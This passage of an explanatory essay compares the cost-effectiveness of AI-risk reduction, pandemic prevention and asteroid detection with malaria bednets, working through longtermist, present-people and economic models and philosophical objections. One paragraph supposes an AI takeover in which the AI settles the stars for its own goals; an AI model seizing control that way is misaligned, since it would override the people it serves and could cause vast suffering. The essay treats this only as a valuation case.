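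Greaves and MacAskill admit that they lack hard quantitative evidence. This matters far more for their estimate of the money's effect than for the estimate of the chance of catastrophe. There are at least surveys on the chance of catastrophe, though their value is uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill cite no trial or survey for the money's effect, and offer the 1% as their own judgement. They also assume the money would reduce the risk, although a badly chosen programme could raise it.

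Their judgement rests partly on how few people were working on the problem. In 2021, they wrote, only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, had AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year. At that rate, a billion dollars would have lasted more than thirty years. They claim only that more money would do a great deal of good in such a neglected field. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the long term. An estimate based on the field in 2021 may therefore be too high for a larger field.

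If no existing project beats bednets on present evidence, proponents argue that society could still pay for research into which projects work, or invest the money until a better opportunity comes up. Research with a good chance of finding something much better than bednets could be very valuable even though it saves nobody directly. That value depends on later governments and donors acting on the results.

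### Lives saved per $100

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for pandemics and asteroids. The table gives the expected number of lives that each $100 saves, or an equivalent benefit in the case of AI:

| | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
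| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These figures are from the 2021 working paper. A later version is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The bednet row uses GiveWell's 2020 cost of about $4,000 per life saved.

The pandemic figures start from work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within 100 years. Their estimates ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method that gives the highest risk, which they regard as flawed, and take the geometric mean of the other two, because an ordinary average of estimates that are orders of magnitude apart depends almost entirely on the larger one. The result is the risk of one in 22,000 that their $250 billion health programme would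 cut by a hundredth.

For asteroids, they rely on Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. They assume a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and that advance warning would cut the extinction risk by 5%. Finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost up to $1.2 billion. Thornley calculates in *Summary* that this would lower the chance of extinction by one in 300 billion.

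By the same method, each $100 that NASA spent on its original survey was worth 500 million lives on the main estimate and 0.05 lives on the restricted one, which is still twice as good as spending $100 on bednets.

### When the number of future lives cancels

AI work does about 5,000 times as much good as pandemic work in every column of the table. Both calculations multiply a fall in extinction risk by the same number of future lives, so that number drops out when we divide one by the other:

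advantage of AI over pandemics = fall in risk per dollar spent on AI ÷ fall in risk per dollar spent on pandemics

Someone choosing between two extinction risks therefore needs to know how likely each catastrophe is and how far spending would reduce that likelihood, but not whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10⁴⁵.

Before rounding, AI's advantage is 5,500 to 1. Greaves and MacAskill put the AI risk at 22 times the pandemic risk. They assume that each programme removes 1% of its risk, at a cost of $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. Multiplying 22 by 250 gives 5,500. Most of AI's lead therefore comes from the assumed cost of reducing the risk, which is the least supported part of the AI estimate.

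The table also compares a "carefully targeted" AI programme with a pandemic programme that strengthens health systems in general, at a cost that Greaves and MacAskill place at the extreme upper end of expectations. A programme aimed at engineered viruses might lower extinction risk far more cheaply. If the chance of an extinction-level pandemic were one in 50, the highest of the three estimates, AI's advantage would fall to about 12 to 1. The table is therefore poor evidence that AI is thousands of times better, though it is good evidence that the size of the future doesn't settle the choice between AI and pandemics.

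The number of future lives affects a comparison with bednets, because the benefit of a net doesn't grow with the length of the future. On the main estimate, pandemic work does billions of times as much good as bednets. On the restricted estimate it does slightly less, saving 0.02 lives per $100 against 0.025 for bednets. But at GiveWell's current price of $5,500 per life, the two are exactly level, because the unrounded pandemic figure is also $5,500 per life. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney treat 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate of future lives. With that number, pandemic work does about 70 times as much good as bednets.

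We can also ask how many lives must be at stake before each kind of work matches bednets at the paper's price of $4,000:

- about 25 billion for AI
- about 140 trillion for pandemics
- about 90,000 trillion for further asteroid detection

On these estimates, the case for asteroid detection depends on people leaving Earth, on digital life, or on humanity surviving here far longer than a typical mammal species does. The case for work on AI risk requires only about three times as many people as are alive today.

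This is also the best reply to doubts about the 1% figure. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, AI work does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, so the estimate could be 4,000 times too high and AI work would still do as much good. A billion dollars would then need to prevent only one in 400,000 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. A donor can strongly distrust Greaves and MacAskill's number and still reach their conclusion, if she expects the money to help on balance and is willing to base her decision on such small probabilities.

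### When it doesn't cancel

The number of future lives cancels out only if both catastrophes destroy the same future, and most wars and pandemics would leave survivors. Suppose a nuclear war kills 99% of humanity, and the survivors' descendants get back to 11 billion people after a thousand years. The loss is then at most about 110 billion lives, which is roughly 0.1% of a future of 10¹⁴ lives and a negligible share of one of 10²⁴. So the number of future lives matters when comparing this war with extinction, as it does with bednets. But if there is a 10% chance that civilisation never recovers, the war is about a tenth as bad as extinction however large the future is, and the number of future lives roughly cancels out again.

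This assumes that the population catches up. If it grew by a fixed percentage each century whatever its size, a war that killed 99% of people would leave every later generation at 1% of the size it would have been, and would be nearly as bad as extinction. In a chapter of the 2025 volume, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden discuss how standard population models bear on this. According to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a forum summary of the chapter, they challenge the common claim that losing the last 1% of humanity is far worse than losing the other 99%.

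An AI takeover could also leave a populated future. In the classic scenario, the AI settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, and it may use an enormous workforce, perhaps of conscious AI systems. If their lives are half as good as the lives people would otherwise have had there, the takeover is half as bad as extinction, and if their lives are bad, it is worse. The populations may also differ. Without a takeover, humanity might have stayed on Earth, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, while an AI that filled the Solar System could create 10³⁰ miserable ones. Preventing that would be worth vastly more than preventing a pandemic that killed everyone.

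Bostrom's maxipok rule for existential risk is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the main defence of this rule depends on Dichotomy, the assumption that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or one particular, very high amount. Dichotomy would also let us count every existential catastrophe as an equal loss. If the future's value can fall anywhere in between, we need to know how each kind of work affects how good the future is likely to be, as well as whether humanity survives.

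The cancellation can also fail for moral reasons. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so the people who would never be born after an extinction-level pandemic have lost nothing. Thornley says AI work would still matter on this view because it can lower the chance of a future full of bad lives, and he thinks every plausible moral view counts this as important. A strict person-affecting view doesn't obviously do so, because an AI takeover would change who is born in later centuries, and most people living under it would not otherwise have existed.

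## The case that counts only people alive today

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a donor who gives no weight to future generations still has a reason to prevent it. She counts about 8.2 billion lives instead of the 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ in the longtermist calculation. Several economists think those 8.2 billion lives are enough to justify far more spending on AI risk. It is less clear that they are enough to make AI work a better use of money than bednets.

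### Why leave future generations out?

A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. It appeals partly because it fits the idea that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. Extinction would harm more than eight billion people, but it would not harm those who are never born as a result.

Critics usually reply with the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government uses up the world's resources and leaves people much poorer two centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive by then are different from those a careful policy would have produced. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, so on a person-affecting view their poverty is no reason to object to it. Few people can accept that. A defender can say that it is better for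 future people to be well off, whoever they are, and still deny that it is better for there to be more of them, but this means giving up the idea that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off.

The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed a related intuition in a slogan: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A couple who decide not to have a child don't seem to have done anything wrong, however happy the child would have been. The philosopher John Broome showed that this neutrality is hard to state consistently. If a child could have either a good life or a better one, and each would be exactly as good as the child never existing, then the two lives would have to be equally good, which contradicts the assumption that one is better. Saying that existence and non-existence can't be compared avoids the contradiction, but it makes it hard to rank any two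 policies that lead to different numbers of people. Distributing bednets also changes the number of people, so the problem applies there too.

Discounting counts future people but gives them less weight the later they live. Newberry's Earthbound future has ten billion lives a century, or 100 million births a year, for a million years. If each birth counts 3% less for every year until it happens, those 10¹⁴ lives count as about 3.3 billion, fewer than the number of people alive now. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies use annual rates of 2% to 7%, on the grounds that money has other uses and that people are impatient. These are good reasons to discount money but weak ones for discounting other people's lives. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

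Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out for a political reason. They think a government that treated the non-existence of those generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley appeal instead to voters' own interests.

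### The billion-dollar example with 8.2 billion lives

With 8.2 billion people alive, the billion dollars in the example would save an expected 82,000 lives, at about $12,200 each. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved, bednets would save more than twice as many people for the same money.

That result uses Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% risk, of which $1 billion removes a hundredth. With the 5% median from the surveys they cite and the same success rate, the programme saves 4.1 million expected lives at about $240 each, and it beats bednets by a factor of more than 20. The cost per life depends on both inputs:

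| Risk of extinction | $1 billion prevents 0.01% of cases | $1 billion prevents 0.1% | $1 billion prevents 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 million | $122,000 | $12,200 |
| 1% | $122,000 | $12,200 | $1,220 |
| 5% | $24,400 | $2,440 | $244 |

To match a benchmark of $5,000 per life saved, each $1 billion has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,000. If the risk is 5%, the money has to prevent only about one in 2,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the risk is 0.1%, it has to prevent one in 41. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the donor's margin for error was a factor of about 4,000. Counting only people alive today, it is about 20 if she accepts the 5% risk, and she has no margin if she accepts 0.1%.

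All these figures assume that everyone alive today will still be alive when the catastrophe comes. People alive now have perhaps 45 years left on average. If the catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next hundred years, only about 45% of them will still be alive when it happens. This raises the $12,200 to about $27,000, and the $244 to about $540. The correction is much smaller if most of the risk falls in the next twenty years.

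### The common-sense case

Laura Duffy of the think tank Rethink Priorities made a more detailed comparison in 2023. Her "common-sense case" counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. This favors AI work more than counting only people alive today would, but it still leaves out nearly all the future people longtermists count.

Duffy modeled a $100 million project to reduce existential risk under twelve sets of assumptions. They differ in the chance that the project affects the risk at all, the chance that it raises the risk, and the size of the change. In her model, bednets avert 19 DALYs per $1,000. The project averts 13 per $1,000 in the most cautious scenario and between 47 and 844 in the others she considers plausible or at least possible.

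A project is ten times as cost-effective as bednets if it lowers the risk by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. The effect in the billion-dollar example is one-fifteenth of that, which is smaller than in even her most cautious scenario. The project is more than 100 times as cost-effective as bednets only in the scenarios she calls implausible. All twelve scenarios assume that the project does good on average, and most of the inputs are her own guesses.

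Bednets may not be the right comparison either. Duffy estimates that campaigns to free hens from cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 human DALYs per $1,000, using weights close to Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel. That is more than in any risk-reduction scenario except the implausible ones. With much lower weights, the figure is 73. A strict person-affecting view would discount these benefits because most of the hens do not exist yet.

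### What a government should pay

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs.

Shulman and Thornley apply it to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

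They propose a set of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that these lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

- The measures save 181,500 American lives in expectation, because a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
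- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who were alive in 2025.

The benefits exceed the costs even with these cautious inputs. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. They also believe a government following this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would.

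Their calculation supports the package as a whole, and AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of it. Nearly all the rest is for pandemics. On their figures, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, but they don't estimate whether it would. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points for the whole package is also a judgement, which they defend as easy to meet.

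### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI risk on its own, beginning with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones gives this comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

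He gets a similar answer from the value of a statistical life. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes at some point in the next two decades, that amounts to about 5% of GDP a year. This is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so he still has to estimate how much of the risk spending can remove.

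In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

The effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

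In the full calculation, each extra dollar removes less of the risk than the one before. His baseline is a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending one year's entire GDP removes half of the rest, and so takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations count for nothing except in the last row:

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
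| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

Jones then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

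These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. At the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their income for ten years, or 1.58 years' income. Even if a year's income is only $56,000, the consumption per person he uses to scale the value of life, that costs each of them $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model values a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If the equation includes all ten years, optimal spending at the baseline is zero. By a rough calculation, it is also zero in more than 80% of the Monte Carlo runs. But with a 5% risk and everything else at the baseline, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year.

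The same correction reduces the simpler estimate from 1.8% to about 0.18%, which for the United States is still some $50 billion a year. Jones's full model also omits the possibility that the first few billion dollars buy unusually cheap reductions in risk. At his baseline, spending a year of US GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 points, about 120 times less per dollar than in the billion-dollar example. A government could reject his large percentages and still have good reason to fund the most promising research.

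### Paying to avoid doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger numbers. They calculate how much consumption a planner acting for humanity would give up every year, forever, to be certain that advanced AI is safe. The planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% under all the growth and discount rates tested.

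The 87.5% is less strange than it sounds because the planner expects safe AI to make consumption grow by 30% a year. At that rate, people who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would return to their starting level in about seven years.

The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model adds up welfare over an endless future, discounted at 3% a year, so the result isn't strictly about people alive today. They calculate what complete safety would be worth, but don't model what safety spending achieves. They conclude that the world invests far too little because current spending is tiny, which follows only if more spending would buy a reasonable amount of safety.

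### Ten million dollars or five thousand

None of these economic arguments shows that AI work saves more lives per dollar than bednets. A US agency will pay about $10 million to save an American life, while GiveWell can save a child's life abroad for $5,500, about 1,800 times less. A programme can easily be worth funding by the agency's standard and still save fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell.

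In the billion-dollar example, a one-in-100,000 fall in the risk saves 3,300 expected lives among 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $33 billion, a return of 33 to 1 for the US government counting only Americans. Worldwide, the programme saves 82,000 expected lives, but the same money spent on bednets would save about 180,000.

The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay for their own safety, so it rises with income. A government can reasonably use it when spending its citizens' taxes to protect them, and money it withheld from AI safety would probably not go to bednets anyway. But it is a poor guide for a donor who cares equally about everyone and can give to either cause. She might still fund AI policy work if a small grant could persuade a government to spend billions that it ought to spend anyway.

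### What delay would cost people alive now

People alive today may also gain a great deal from advanced AI, through higher incomes and better medicine. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a delay of a few years is trivial compared with the loss of the whole future. If only present people count, delay matters much more, because someone who dies a year before a cure arrives gets nothing from it.

Jones (2023), in *The AI Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, weighs growth against existential risk. In his thought experiment AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones summarised the findings in a 2025 talk:

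- If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should accept a risk of up to 33%.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, which economists call higher risk aversion, the limit drops to 2% or less.
- If AI also halves death rates, the limit is about 25% even for very risk-averse people.

Longer lives make such a difference because rich people gain little from more goods but a great deal from more years of life. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%, even for growth of 30% a year, under their preferred assumptions, which include the faster decline in the value of extra goods and no medical gains.

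Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, but would have 400 if superintelligence went well. Taking the gamble would lengthen her expected life as long as the chance of immediate death was below 90%. Bostrom's models also account for factors such as progress in safety and the declining value of extra years, and he finds that high risks are still often worth taking. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

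The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in an introductory note that the paper leaves out other important factors, including the impersonal value of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on very large medical gains, for which the evidence is speculative.

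About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of those alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a pause that delayed it by a year would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to save more present lives than it lost. If AI would only halve the death rate, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by a little under 0.4 points. Safety research that doesn't slow AI down avoids this loss of life, so a donor who counts only present people could oppose a pause and still fund the research.

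## Objections to treating present problems as unimportant

Someone who believes that AI work does a million times as much good per dollar as bednets may conclude that malaria hardly matters. Bostrom came close to this in 2002, when he wrote that even the world wars and AIDS were, in the big picture, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Some critics accept the ratio but deny that it makes malaria unimportant. Others reject the way of adding up people's interests that produces the ratio, or think the ratio leaves out much of what malaria work achieves.

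### Rank and importance

A ratio of a million between two options doesn't measure how good either one is. A million dollars spent on malaria nets saves about 180 people, whatever the same money would do elsewhere. If we learned that the future will hold ten times as many people as we thought, the ratio would rise to ten million, but malaria would still kill as many children next year, and each death would be just as bad. Greaves and MacAskill make only the comparative claim, so their argument doesn't support calling malaria deaths trivial.

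Ranking malaria below AI risk is different from calling it unimportant, but that distinction won't comfort the families who go without nets. If AI work is a million times better at the margin, a donor with a fixed budget will give all of it to AI work, however much she cares about malaria. The distinction matters more for other people's decisions. A health ministry has no reason to close its malaria programme because of how a donor ranks uses for her next dollar, unless the savings would go to AI safety.

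The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that we should prevent suffering when we can without sacrificing anything of comparable significance. In *An Emergency in Global Health*, he applies this principle to the recent cuts in health aid and asks readers to give. A longtermist can accept the principle but refuse the request, because she thinks money spent on bed nets sacrifices something comparable, namely the future lives it could have saved in expectation. To answer her, a critic has to deny that many tiny chances of saving someone are comparable to a child's death.

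### Claims that don't add up

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. It seems wrong to leave him there until the match ends, even if millions of viewers are enjoying it. Anti-aggregationists explain this by saying that moral claims belong to individual people. They think we should compare these claims one against another, and that many small claims do not add up to a large one.

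Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen used this idea against longtermism in separate papers in 2022. In a simple case, Ann will certainly die unless she gets a drug, but her doctors could instead split it among a billion people and lower each one's risk of death by one in 100 million. Splitting the drug saves ten lives in expectation, so an expected-lives calculation favours it by ten to one. An anti-aggregationist would still give the drug to Ann, because she would otherwise lose her life, while each of the others would miss out on a reduction in risk smaller than the risks people accept on ordinary car journeys.

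There is a good reply if the billion risks are independent. About ten people will then die without the drug, and each of them loses as much as Ann would, though we can't name them yet. Suppose the doctors face this choice a million times, with someone picked at random to be Ann each time. If Ann always gets the drug, each person has about a one in 1,000 chance of being saved. If the doctors always split it, each has about a one in 100 chance. Before knowing who would be ill, everyone would vote for splitting it.

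With extinction, people's risks aren't independent, because either everyone dies or nobody does. In the matching version of the case, the split drug has a one in 100 million chance of saving all billion people and otherwise saves no one. If Ann gets the drug instead, almost certainly no one else will die as a result. Curran argues that work against catastrophes typically gives future people only extremely weak claims to help, whether we judge those claims by people's prospects in advance or by how things turn out.

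A child who sleeps under a net isn't in Ann's position either. In GiveWell's Guinea example, each person who uses a net has roughly a one in 1,100 chance of being saved by it. In the billion-dollar example, the AI programme gives everyone alive a one in 100,000 chance of being saved, so a net user's claim is about 90 times stronger. But if the risk of extinction is 5% and the programme removes a hundredth of it, everyone's chance is one in 2,000. The two claims are then close enough that an anti-aggregationist has no clear reason to prefer nets.

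A small donor who spends $5,500 on nets gives each person she reaches about the same protection as a large programme would. If she gives the money to the AI programme instead, she lowers each person's risk by only about one in 18 billion. This is also a problem for anti-aggregationists, because about 180,000 donors could each refuse on the grounds that their own gift does so little for each person. Together they would turn down a programme that each might have supported if she had been deciding about the whole billion dollars.

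Many people hold a softer view, that weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. On this view, enough lost legs could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. Heikkinen argues that such views also conflict with strong longtermism, and that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to try to accommodate them.

Longtermists can reply that strict anti-aggregation would also change how charities fight malaria. If $50,000 could pay either for surgery certain to save one child or for bed nets that would save about nine children nobody can identify in advance, a strict anti-aggregationist would choose the surgery. Few critics of longtermism want to run global health that way. The softer view may avoid this result, but only if giving someone a 1 in 1,100 chance of being saved counts as close enough to saving someone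 from certain death, and its defenders then have to explain why a 1 in 2,000 chance doesn't count.

### Justice and repair

Some critics object that donors are not free to choose where their money would do the most good. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argued in 2016 that many donors owe their wealth partly to unjust institutions, so some of their giving is repayment rather than generosity. A man who owes his neighbour $1,000 can't settle the debt by sending the money to a charity that would do more good with it.

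The philosopher Alice Crary objects to the method of ranking itself. She thinks that by looking for measurable good per dollar, effective altruists neglect the political and economic structures that keep people poor. In her view, longtermism makes this worse by turning attention from people who suffer injustice now to people who may never exist. Émile Torres, a former longtermist, worries that someone convinced that trillions of lives depend on a certain outcome may tolerate or do terrible things to bring it about.

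Longtermists usually reply that duties of justice are real but limited. Most of us think a person should break a promise, or delay repaying a debt, if that is the only way to save a life. Even Thorstad (2023), a critic of longtermism, says in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that objections from duty are hard to defend if critics accept the longtermist's numbers. He cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early asteroid searches saved future lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each, and asks whether it is obvious that we shouldn't buy lives at that price. He expects many of these objections to be stronger when critics also challenge the numbers.

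The billion-dollar example supports the longtermist if 100 trillion future lives are at stake. The programme then saves lives at $1 each, and a donor's duty of repair would have to be very strong to outweigh that. But if only people alive today count and the risk is 0.1%, the programme saves fewer lives than bed nets would, so the longtermist has no large benefit to weigh against the donor's duty.

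Philosophers also dispute whether the reply works even when the numbers are right. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to choices in which the longtermist option violates no serious moral constraint and asks for no great personal sacrifice. Cordelli would say that donors who spend money they owe to others violate such a constraint. Donors might also think they can delay paying a debt to pull someone out of a river, but not to buy a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

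Torres's worry raises a harder problem for longtermists. If astronomical stakes can outweigh a debt, it is unclear why they can't also outweigh someone's right not to be killed or robbed. A longtermist can answer that violating a right requires much more justification than delaying a payment. But stakes of 10²⁴ lives would exceed almost any threshold she could set, so she needs a reason either to treat some rights as absolute or not to take the numbers at face value when rights are involved.

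Cordelli's argument applies only to the money a donor owes as repair. Once she has paid that debt, she may spend the rest as she thinks best, so she could accept the whole argument and still give a large part of her money to AI safety.

### What malaria work does for the long run

Bednets have effects beyond the lives they save. Children who survive grow up, work and pay taxes, and healthier countries tend to become richer. Thorstad uses a benchmark of about $100 per year of life saved for global health, which leaves out these later benefits. He calls leaving them out a "strong concession", since there is broad agreement that health and anti-poverty work contributes to economic development.

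To estimate the omitted benefits, suppose a billion dollars of bed nets saves 180,000 people, about one in 45,000 of those now alive, and each lives another 60 years. If humanity's progress is proportional to the number of people contributing to it, the world ends up about half a day ahead of where it would have been. If civilisation also ends on a fixed date whatever we do, the gain is worth at most half a day of life in civilisation's final, most advanced state.

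In the Earthbound future, with 100 million births a year, half a day is worth about 130,000 lives. That nearly doubles the value of the nets. The effect is much larger if humanity fills the Solar System, because half a day then contains vastly more life:

| Expected future lives | AI programme's lead over nets, direct benefits only | Lead with half a day of progress added |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 5,500 times | 3,200 times |
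| 10²⁴ | 55 trillion times | 75 million times |

The second row uses Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% chance of a Solar System future. The calculation is crude, but it supports Tomasik's point that the most extreme ratios leave out the long-run effects of bed nets. A longtermist can include those effects and still rank AI work far ahead.

Faster progress could also do harm by bringing dangerous technologies before anyone has learned to control them. And if a saved life matters for the future mainly because of what that person produces, then some lives will matter more than others. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who helped to develop longtermism, followed this reasoning in his 2013 doctoral thesis. He found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries are more productive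 and innovate more. Torres cites the passage as evidence against longtermism, but anyone who defends bednets by their effect on the far future risks reaching the same conclusion as Beckstead.

A different argument compares saving lives in ordinary times with saving them during a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe leaves only one person in a thousand alive. Each extra survivor then makes up a thousand times as large a share of humanity, and may do a thousand times as much for recovery. But catastrophes that severe are rare. If the chance of one is below one in a thousand, and a life costs the same to save in both cases, saving lives in ordinary times does more for the long run in expectation.

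Existing forecasts don't support that conclusion. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. A power law through these two points implies about a 3% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 99.9% of people. At equal cost, preparing to save a life in such a catastrophe would then be worth at least 30 times as much as saving one now. If we instead assume a 0.1% chance of extinction, the preparation would still be worth about ten times as much.

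Severe catastrophes account for most of the total expected benefit, but it is easy to get the opposite answer from the same forecasts. If we sort catastrophes by the population before divided by the population after, and cut this scale into slices one unit wide, the slice at 1,000 has only about 35% as much expected benefit as the slice at 1. But there are 9,000 slices between 1,000 and 10,000 and only nine between 1 and 10. The weak point in the case for preparing is the assumption of equal cost, since nobody knows what it costs to save a life in a disaster that has never happened.

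Longtermists also have a general reason to distrust arguments that bednets are best for the far future. GiveWell selected nets because they save children's lives cheaply today, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the best way to influence the world a thousand years from now. In a 2016 essay, Gregory Lewis called this kind of result "suspicious convergence". He gave the example of a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts, then claims it is also the best way to improve human welfare when a friend says she cares more about that.

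Lewis's point counts against the claim that nets are the *best* option for the future, but it doesn't show that they have no effect on it. The point also applies to longtermists who say that AI safety is the best use of money even if only present people count. They can at least explain the coincidence, since extinction would both kill present people and prevent future ones.

Some health work aims at lasting effects from the start. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, a Center for Global Development post, proposes spending $50 million a year to help about 30 governments build agencies that decide which treatments to pay for. It estimates benefits of $270 million a year, assuming that half of the agencies fail and that each of the other 15 spends $2 million a year and matches the nine-to-one return of India's agency. The estimate is not neutral,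 because the post's author has managed a programme of this kind for many years.

The same post recommends giving $2.5 billion a year directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries, at about $200 per DALY averted. By its own estimate, this buys less health than nets do, but it supports systems that keep working after the donors leave. A donor who cares about the next fifty years may well prefer this tradeoff. For a longtermist, whose far future begins in about a century, the spending matters only if those systems are still making a difference by then.

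### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

AI already harms people. Companies use biased systems to screen job applicants, criminals use cloned voices for fraud, and some workers lose their jobs to automation. Critics of the AI safety movement often say that talk of extinction distracts the public from these problems. If they are right, ranking extinction first does harm that the expected-lives calculation leaves out.

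Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in a study published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different risks.

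The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

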